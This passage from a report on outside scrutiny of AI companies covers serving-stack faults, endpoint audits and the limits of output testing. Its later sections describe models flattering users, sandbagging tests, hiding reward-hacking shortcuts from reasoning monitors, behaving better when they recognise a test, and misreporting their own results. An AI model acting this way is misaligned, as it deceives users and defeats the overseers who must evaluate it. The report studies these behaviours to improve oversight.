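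METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI would take over AI research, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The report therefore gave readers some information about usage and capabilities, but not enough to check the company's reasoning.

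METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders could not have established that qualification from the public report alone.

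METR had much less information for a separate review of the August report's section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

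OpenAI's August account is unusually informative about safety mitigations and governance, but it came after the damage. OpenAI disclosed which internal work its monitors had covered and that on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. It also published a new rule that staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had published its monitoring coverage in June, an outside expert could have asked why it was testing hacking skills without reading the agents' reasoning.

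### The case for keeping internal use private

Attackers could use the same information, such as a list of unmonitored systems, to decide where to begin. METR itself accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security. This is a strong reason to delay or withhold technical details, but hardly a reason to withhold a rule about who can stop a test. Companies can also publish after making repairs, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

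Companies also need room to experiment. Researchers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and most strange results never harm anyone. If a company had to publish every strange result, its staff might run fewer tests or avoid writing down what they found. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR similarly worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this influenced its decisions about drafting and redactions. Periodic reports on a company's overall internal use would be less burdensome than a report on every prototype.

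Restrictions on research also take money and time. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its new safeguards, and it reported significant expense and delay. But these came from changing how it worked, and publishing a description of its existing monitoring would have taken far less money and time.

Trade secrecy has had the clearest effect on what outsiders can read. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help competitors make faster progress. That could be a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since rivals who learned to speed up their research might develop dangerous models sooner.

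The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to weigh it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on such private judgements, because it has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An auditor can privately confirm that a company ran a monitor, but researchers need to see the evidence to judge whether the monitor is good enough. For the Anthropic assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where its conclusions depend on material they cannot check.

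## The systems that run the model for users

Users of a released model never deal with its weights directly. Their requests pass through software and hardware that the company running the model can change at any time without changing the model's name. If the developer has published the weights, dozens of other companies may also sell access to the model, each with its own machines and settings.

### From a question to an answer

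When somebody asks a chatbot a question, a router, the software that distributes requests, picks a server to handle it. Large services run groups of servers with different chips and settings, so the choice can affect the answer. Some companies only resell access to models, and their routers pass the question on to another company.

The server's software then adds hidden instructions, called the system prompt, which can cover how long answers should be and what to refuse. If the company also uses filters, a user who gets a refusal often can't tell whether the model or a filter produced it.

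Next, the server runs the text through the model's weights. If these are 16-bit numbers, a model with 70 billion of them takes up 140 gigabytes. Quantization, which the transparency index covers in a single indicator, saves memory and time by storing the numbers less precisely. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. The model shrinks to about 35 gigabytes, but its calculations are all slightly inaccurate.

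The calculation gives every possible next token a probability. For example, "Paris" might get 95%, "the" 3%, and thousands of other tokens the rest. Sampling code then chooses one. When a setting called temperature is zero, the code always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely ones more often. The provider may also exclude very unlikely tokens or penalise words that have already appeared. The chosen token is added to the text used to calculate the next one, so one odd choice can change the rest of the answer.

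A compiler translates these steps into instructions for a particular type of chip. Different chips and compilers add numbers in different orders and round them at different points, so their results differ slightly. These differences seldom matter, but they can change which token the model produces when two are almost equally likely.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested how much serving software affects a model's results by comparing five inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its answers, with a standard reference program. The weights, type of chip and requested settings stayed the same. A small DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems with the reference program but 61.9% with an engine called Ollama. Two of Ollama's defaults explained much of the gap. Removing its penalty on repetition, which probably hurts a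 model that has to restate numbers as it works, raised the score by 11.7 points. Removing the extra start marker it put before each question raised the score by 7.4 points.

Methods of speeding up the calculation had smaller effects, up to about 3.5 points on a test of 198 science questions, and did not consistently raise or lower scores. Users can correct a bad default once they know about it, but the rounding differences are hard to remove without slowing the engine. The experiment covered models with 4 to 30 billion weights, so the effects may differ for the largest commercial models. Researchers often omit the engine from their papers even though it can affect their results. Of 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models locally but shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

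### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that served the model.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's router started sending some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the model that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

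Some users were affected much more than others because the router tended to send follow-up messages to the same server. If 0.8% of all messages in 10,000 conversations of 50 messages each went to the wrong server, there would be 4,000 bad answers. If the router chose a server afresh for every message, those answers would be spread over about 3,300 conversations, most with only one. If it never switched servers during a conversation, they would all fall in 80 conversations, where every answer would be bad. A few users would then be furious, and the rest would not understand their complaints.

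On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. As a result, the servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who wrote in English got replies with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The history of the remaining bug began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token. The compiler had switched part of the calculation from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, so different parts could identify different tokens as the most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, and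 this method returned completely wrong results for some models and some numbers of simultaneous requests. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly slower.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and tried changes on small groups first, but none of this revealed the problems. A benchmark can miss them if they affect few questions. Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, but only 40% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions are misrouted, the score falls by about 0.3 points, but chance alone typically moves it by more than a point. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points. That drop is hard to miss, but it appears only if the benchmark questions go through the same routers as customers' requests. Anthropic also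 found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted answer could still earn full marks. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Anthropic's privacy rules protect customers by limiting engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules also kept engineers from seeing the failed conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

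### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in Claude Code and two related products.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of thinking that Claude Code did by default, because long pauses made the program look frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the change lowered intelligence slightly and made waits much shorter. The company explained the change in a message inside the product, but users objected, and it restored the old default a month later.

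Later that month, Anthropic tried to speed up conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made it delete the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

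In April the company added word limits to the system prompt, including a limit of 100 words for most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in performance.

| Change | Began | Fix or reversal | Did Anthropic intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
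| Router used the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | No |
| Unlikely tokens got high probabilities | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | No |
| Sampling code dropped the likeliest token | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | No |
| Claude Code thought less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Yes |
| Claude Code deleted old reasoning at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | It meant to delete it once |
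| System prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Yes |

The 2025 faults were all accidents in the systems that run the model. In 2026, those systems were working properly, but Anthropic made two of the changes deliberately and misjudged their drawbacks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, stressed that the models themselves did not cause the problems. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, which can be true even though it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in the product.

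Developers who connected their own software directly to Claude were unaffected in 2026, so an outside tester using that connection would have seen nothing wrong. To find the fault, the tester would have had to use Claude Code itself and, in one case, leave it idle for an hour first.

### Testing whether an endpoint runs the model it names

A single answer can't show whether an endpoint is running the advertised model, because the same model can answer the same question in many ways. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) therefore compares sets of answers. An auditor runs the published weights on a list of prompts, sends the same prompts to the endpoint, and uses a statistical test to estimate whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

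The test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the published weights, z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, and E means the average over many such pairs. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The function k, called a string kernel, measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the sets have the same source, answers are as similar between sets as within them, so the MMD is close to zero.

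Suppose that, for the same prompt, the published weights produce "the cat sat", "the cat slept" and "the dog sat", while the endpoint returns "a cat sat", "a cat sat" and "a dog sat". Each word counts as one token. Pairs of answers from the published weights match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. Pairs of answers from the endpoint match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The nine pairs with one answer from each set have 11 matches, an average of 1.22. The MMD is 1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.22, or about 1.56.

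To judge whether 1.56 is unusually high, the auditor can calculate the MMD for each of the ten ways to divide the six answers into two groups of three. The real division gives the highest MMD. But even if the endpoint were serving the advertised model, this would happen one time in ten. That is too often for the usual 5% standard, so the auditor needs more answers.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a changed model. The changes included quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text so that the provider can recognise the text later. Detection is harder with real endpoints because they often return plain text without showing where tokens begin and end. Under those conditions, the test always caught a 4-bit version of one Llama model but caught the 8-bit version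 in only 7% of trials.

The researchers then audited 31 endpoints that nine companies were running for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. Liang co-founded Together. The researchers disclosed this and said the company had not seen the results before publication.

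A failed test shows that the answers differ, not that they are worse or that the provider is dishonest. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the original model's, which an undisclosed setting could explain. Still, one of its endpoints was about as far from the published Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, a large difference for a service that uses Llama's name. Only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimisation that might change the answers. The others that had made such changes were withholding that information, since a company knows how it has configured its own servers.

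### Better tests, and the problem of honest differences

A provider could try to cheat this test by recognising the repeated prompts, which look unusual, and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that asks each question only once and uses ordinary questions from real conversations.

For each question, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and generates 100 from the published weights. The auditor then scores each answer by how high the published model would have ranked its tokens. If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer's score should be equally likely to land anywhere among the other 100. Over 100 questions, about ten of the endpoint's answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the top tenth, the endpoint is probably running something else.

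In simulations where a provider secretly replaced some answers, the rank-based test detected 4-bit versions better than the MMD test for all three models, though only slightly better for Llama. It also reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Formatting caused fewer false alarms with the rank-based test. When one provider's software removed the space at the start of each answer, shifting every character by one place, the MMD test reported a difference every time, while the rank-based test did so in only 19% of trials.

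Both methods have trouble with honest providers, which often add system prompts or choose their own sampling settings. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted both tests to tolerate such differences. With 200 short requests, the adjusted tests lost all power to detect a provider that replaced 10% of its answers with those of a similar model.

Their own test first finds the one temperature that best fits all the answers, because an honest setting tends to shift them together. It then counts the answers that the advertised model would still be very unlikely to give. With 200 requests, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request type. It raised false alarms in at most 7% of audits of 26 ordinary endpoints, and each audit cost less than 16 cents in charges. The researchers had to rely on the providers' own descriptions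 and a short check to classify those endpoints as honest, so some may have been dishonest. The test almost never detected one deployment of the model's previous version when answers were long.

Quantization is especially hard to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a small model and found that 42% of requests of one kind revealed its 4-bit version, but only 6% of requests of another kind did. An endpoint may therefore pass an audit because the audit used the wrong kind of request.

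### How much providers differ

Mei and colleagues examined 37 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Eight used 4-bit weights, at least six ignored the temperature the user requested, and two documented adding their own system prompt. Ten did not state the precision of their weights. A customer who chose by the model's name alone could get any of these endpoints.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted models across 29 providers in late 2025. Listed prices were fairly similar, but speed, error handling and the maximum length of text an endpoint could accept varied much more. These differences can affect the answer as well as the wait, since an endpoint that can't accept a whole contract can't summarise it properly. The study did not test whether the answers were equally good. The researchers also run a service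 that chooses between providers, so they benefit if customers believe the differences are large.

Some endpoints appear to run a different model from the one advertised. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested endpoints with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its mistakes are as recognisable as its correct answers. Of 28 endpoints on six platforms, 7 did not match the advertised model. Many were resellers, which have an obvious incentive to substitute another model, so the proportion may be lower among large cloud companies. The method also works for closed models once an auditor has collected reference answers from a trusted source. Checking an endpoint advertised as running GPT-6 Astra costs about 67 cents.

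Developers of open-weight models have their own reasons to check how other companies run them. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, says it found that its K2 model performed inconsistently at other providers. It released a free tool for comparing providers, and later a broader one that its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* presents as a way to verify that others run its models accurately. Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it isn't a neutral judge, but anyone can rerun its tests.

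### Changes in what a model refuses

Most of these audits look for any difference in the answers. A change in safety is harder to notice if the model still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the quality of the writing held steady or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a 4-bit version of a very small Llama model scored 8 points higher than the original on a measure of text quality, but its refusal rate was 68 percentage points lower.

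One common 4-bit format changed refusals by less than three points in every model tested, as judged by another AI model, while two other 4-bit formats changed them by more than 50 points in some models. A provider that disclosed only "4-bit" would therefore leave out which format it used, which can greatly affect refusals. Kadadekar tested only models with up to about seven billion weights, which is small by commercial standards.

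Other ways of saving memory can have similar effects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested 11 models with up to 72 billion weights and found that safety behaviour collapsed suddenly when the temporary data that a model stores about a conversation was kept less precisely. This happened at six bits in one family of models and only at two bits in another, and a standard measure of how well a model predicts text did not reveal it. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that one Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96% to 37% when software condensed long prompts. Pape and colleagues found that changing only the inference engine changed one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training) by 8.9 points.

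Quantization can affect safety in either direction. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization sometimes made models refuse more, and moderate 4-bit compression preserved or improved their trustworthiness. The evidence supports retesting safety after a change to the serving system, but not assuming that every cheaper version is dangerous.

These experiments used open-weight models, whose settings researchers can control. Researchers studying a closed model can only compare its answers. In June 2026 a researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview both directly through Google and through the reseller OpenRouter at the same time. A panel of 11 AI models judged that Gemini had complied with 57% of the requests sent through OpenRouter and 12% of those sent directly. Sending both batches through OpenRouter produced matching results, so the testing method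 did not create the gap.

The researcher later found a smaller gap between two OpenRouter routes that reported the same dated version of the model. Compliance on that version also fell from 57% to 19% over 12 days, by a stricter automatic count. The cause could be different weights, hidden instructions or other settings, and OpenRouter's labels were the only evidence of which route was which. The test covered one model, one reseller and 100 requests, with a system prompt that told the model to follow even harmful instructions. The researcher therefore presents the result as proof that such a gap can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Even one case shows that a safety result may not apply to everyone who uses a model of the same name.

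### Why users noticed first

Users found the faults in Claude before Anthropic did, partly because millions of people make far more varied requests than any benchmark contains, and some of them will hit a rare bug repeatedly. In 2026, users also had the version of Claude Code that was on sale, while many Anthropic staff were using a different one to test new features. Programmers notice a decline quickly because bad code fails to run.

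Users could see only the symptoms. They could not tell whether the cause was a routing mistake, a bad system prompt or chance, and in both years Anthropic at first found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Anthropic credits users' reports with helping it find the causes, but its own engineers investigated, and its own postmortems are the main account of what happened. The complaints do not meet this report's standard of scrutiny, because the users lacked access to the systems and the engineers who investigated were not independent.

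This partly supports the visibility explanation. When a fault in a hidden system had visible effects, people paid attention, and Anthropic published an unusual amount of technical detail. But users notice some faults much more easily than others. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a crime, and those who do are unlikely to complain when it agrees. A model could lose much of its tendency to refuse without prompting complaints like those that exposed the Claude bugs.

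Open-weight models are a better comparison because they are served in much the same way as closed models, but outsiders can get a trustworthy copy to test against. Most of the statistical audits concern open-weight models, as the visibility explanation predicts. Cost is a poor explanation for the lack of audits elsewhere, since a single check costs less than a dollar. Risk may explain some of the difference, since many competing companies run the same open-weight models and have an incentive to cut corners. Even for these models, Gao and colleagues could show only that all of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's weights, and they could not make the company explain why.

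## Whether testing the finished model can replace checks on earlier stages

Perhaps outsiders seldom examine the hidden stages because they don't need to. A model affects its users only through its answers and actions, so a careless filter or faulty grader harms them only if it changes one of these, and testing can find any such change. One good set of tests would then cover filtering, fine-tuning and serving. It would also cost less than inspecting each stage and would not expose trade secrets, so a sensible examiner would spend nearly all the available time testing outputs.

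Testing the finished model does not address harm that occurs while a company is building a model, such as the exposure of Mercor's workers or the break-in at Hugging Face. For faults in a released model, it can replace earlier checks if three conditions hold. The tests have to include the situation that triggers the fault. The tested model has to be the one people use, running on the same kind of system. The model also has to behave the same way whether or not somebody is testing it.

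### How many tests a rare fault takes

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, at random. Each prompt has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is:

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If a fault occurs on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 prompts has just under a 10% chance of triggering it at least once. The chance is about 63% with 10,000 prompts and reaches 95% at roughly 30,000. For other rare faults, dividing three by the fault's rate gives approximately the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance.

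A fault this rare can still affect many people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The last column of the table assumes that each of them sent one message a week, which is surely too few.

| How often the fault appears | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cases in 500 million messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 million |
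| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 50 |

Software can easily send 30,000 prompts, but somebody still has to find the bad answers, and there would be only about three. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, a person has to pick those three out of about 33 flagged answers. If the grader also misses half of the bad answers, the tester needs 60,000 prompts for the same chance of catching one.

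The calculation also assumes that every test prompt has the same small chance of causing the fault. But some faults appear only in response to a specific trigger, like the phrase that set off the poisoned models, and ten million prompts without that trigger will not reveal them.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to make test prompts much more like real use. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's reply, and has the new model write another. This way, testers don't have to guess what users will ask. Automatic graders then count known kinds of bad behaviour, while a separate search looks for new ones.

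Forecasts made by replaying conversations were accurate enough to be useful. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted it in 7. The method would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search.

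The method works less well for small changes. Of all 20 types of misbehaviour measured for GPT-5.4, it predicted only 11 better than an assumption of no change would have. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The experiment also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, where a model may behave differently.

In their worst forecast, Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the testing software and the software that ran ChatGPT. Without those differences, the researchers estimate, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI controlled both systems and still failed to match them, so an outsider is unlikely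 to do better.

Outsiders can still use part of the method. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Independent testers could learn much from such forecasts if the developer gave them access to the model before release.

### An update that passed its tests

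OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards in reinforcement learning, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

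The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But that trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so the company was partly judging the update by the same signal that had helped make it worse. No test before release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive, a decision it later called wrong.

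Supporters of output testing can fairly cite this case. The fault was plain in the model's answers, a few experts had sensed it, and OpenAI saw that something was wrong after only a weekend of real use. A test for sycophancy would probably have caught it, and the company promised to add one. But someone first had to think of testing for sycophancy. The new reward was a good reason to do so, and nobody outside OpenAI knew about it.

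OpenAI's own staff knew about the reward and had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but that didn't prevent the problem. An outsider reading the training plan might also have missed it, or might have objected and been overruled. Access to the process would have made it easier to ask the right question, but it would not have forced OpenAI to act on the answer.

### Searches for planted faults

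Researchers can measure what testers miss by planting a fault and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to get high ratings from the automatic scorers used in training, even where those scorers had known flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

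This result suggests that access to the development process helps, but it comes from one model and four teams. The successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the comparison does not show how much each helped.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger version of the exercise with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and had been further trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. Using ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58%. That tool had another model write many text openings, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format.

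Tools for examining the model's internal calculations did worse than the best prompting tools, and one of them cut the success rate to 22.3%. This is good evidence that clever tests of a model's outputs can work better than examining its internals. It doesn't show how useful training records are, because none of the tools gave the investigator access to the training data.

The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. An auditor who found nothing in a commercial model therefore would not be able to judge how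 reassuring that was without knowing how the company had trained it.

A model that hides what it can do may be even harder to identify. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and the other three behaved in odd but harmless ways. A separate team spent 160 working hours questioning the models and examining their internals. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging.

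The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than expected from random guessing. The extra training was more useful for measuring ability. Training on one correct example was enough to make the sandbagging models show their full skill, though some harmless models improved as well. Taylor and colleagues caution that faults that arise by accident may be easier to find, because they had trained these models to deceive testers.

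### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Testers, like the monitors inside AI companies, read models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a mistake at Google that made such reasoning less informative. During one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly.

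The model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The features of solutions associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common, according to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 the model took at the start of training, it took 126 by the end. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and about 46 at the end, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a slight improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and disclosing a smaller share of them.

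Google also looked at a comparable run in which the process that assigned rewards could no longer see the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence in the faulty run. The faulty run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so these figures don't describe the Gemini models that Google sells.

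Testers could still have found the shortcuts by checking the finished work closely, and Google must have done something similar to count the ones the model didn't mention. But a training error that made a model's reasoning less trustworthy would be visible in the settings of the training run, not in the finished model's answers.

Other development decisions can have the same effect even when nobody makes a mistake. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI, studies two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is solving problems without writing the steps down, which improved with better pretraining and some architecture changes. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text from other models.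 The researchers call these measures imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

Testers may also not measure a problem until after release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this at release because the relevant benchmark did not exist yet.

### Models that recognise a test

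Leading models are good at telling tests from real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort examples, the model labelled almost all of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group Neo Research found the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, and OpenAI accepts that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

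In a November 2026 forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice reports giving Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

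Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. Some of its cheating was easy to miss. peralice at first thought the automatic grader was raising false alarms, then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. These results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and right and wrong descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between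 tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that every model behaves slightly worse in real work than in tests.

Training a model to behave well can also make it better at recognising tests. In the 2025 study *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two models not to take covert actions, such as secretly working against their instructions. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. The share of cases in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the researchers think this increased recognition probably explains part of the improvement. The 2.2-point rise cannot explain most of the 12.6-point fall unless o3 also recognised many tests without writing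 so.

Outsiders who see only a model's answers can't rule out that it behaves well because it recognises a test, but its developer can investigate this. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes one of Anthropic's system cards, which describes such an experiment. Anthropic's researchers suppressed an internal signal related to recognising tests, and the model's misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The experiment required access to the model's internal calculations, which customers don't have.

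### Faults that need records

Output testing is best at finding faults that are fairly common, appear in ordinary use and are easy to recognise in an answer. It can also reveal how changes combine, which records alone may not. Each part of the GPT-4o update had looked beneficial by itself, and a list of the parts would not have shown how strongly the finished model would flatter people. Examiners looking for faults like these can sensibly concentrate on outputs.

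The table compares what testers and record-keepers could learn about faults from different stages.

| Fault | What tests of the finished model can show | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery in everyday conversations | The fault itself, if a test measures it | The list of rewards used in training |
| Bad behaviour with a secret trigger | Nothing, unless a tester hits on the trigger | The sources of the training documents |
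| A trait learned from data that look clean | The trait, but not where it came from | Which model wrote the data |
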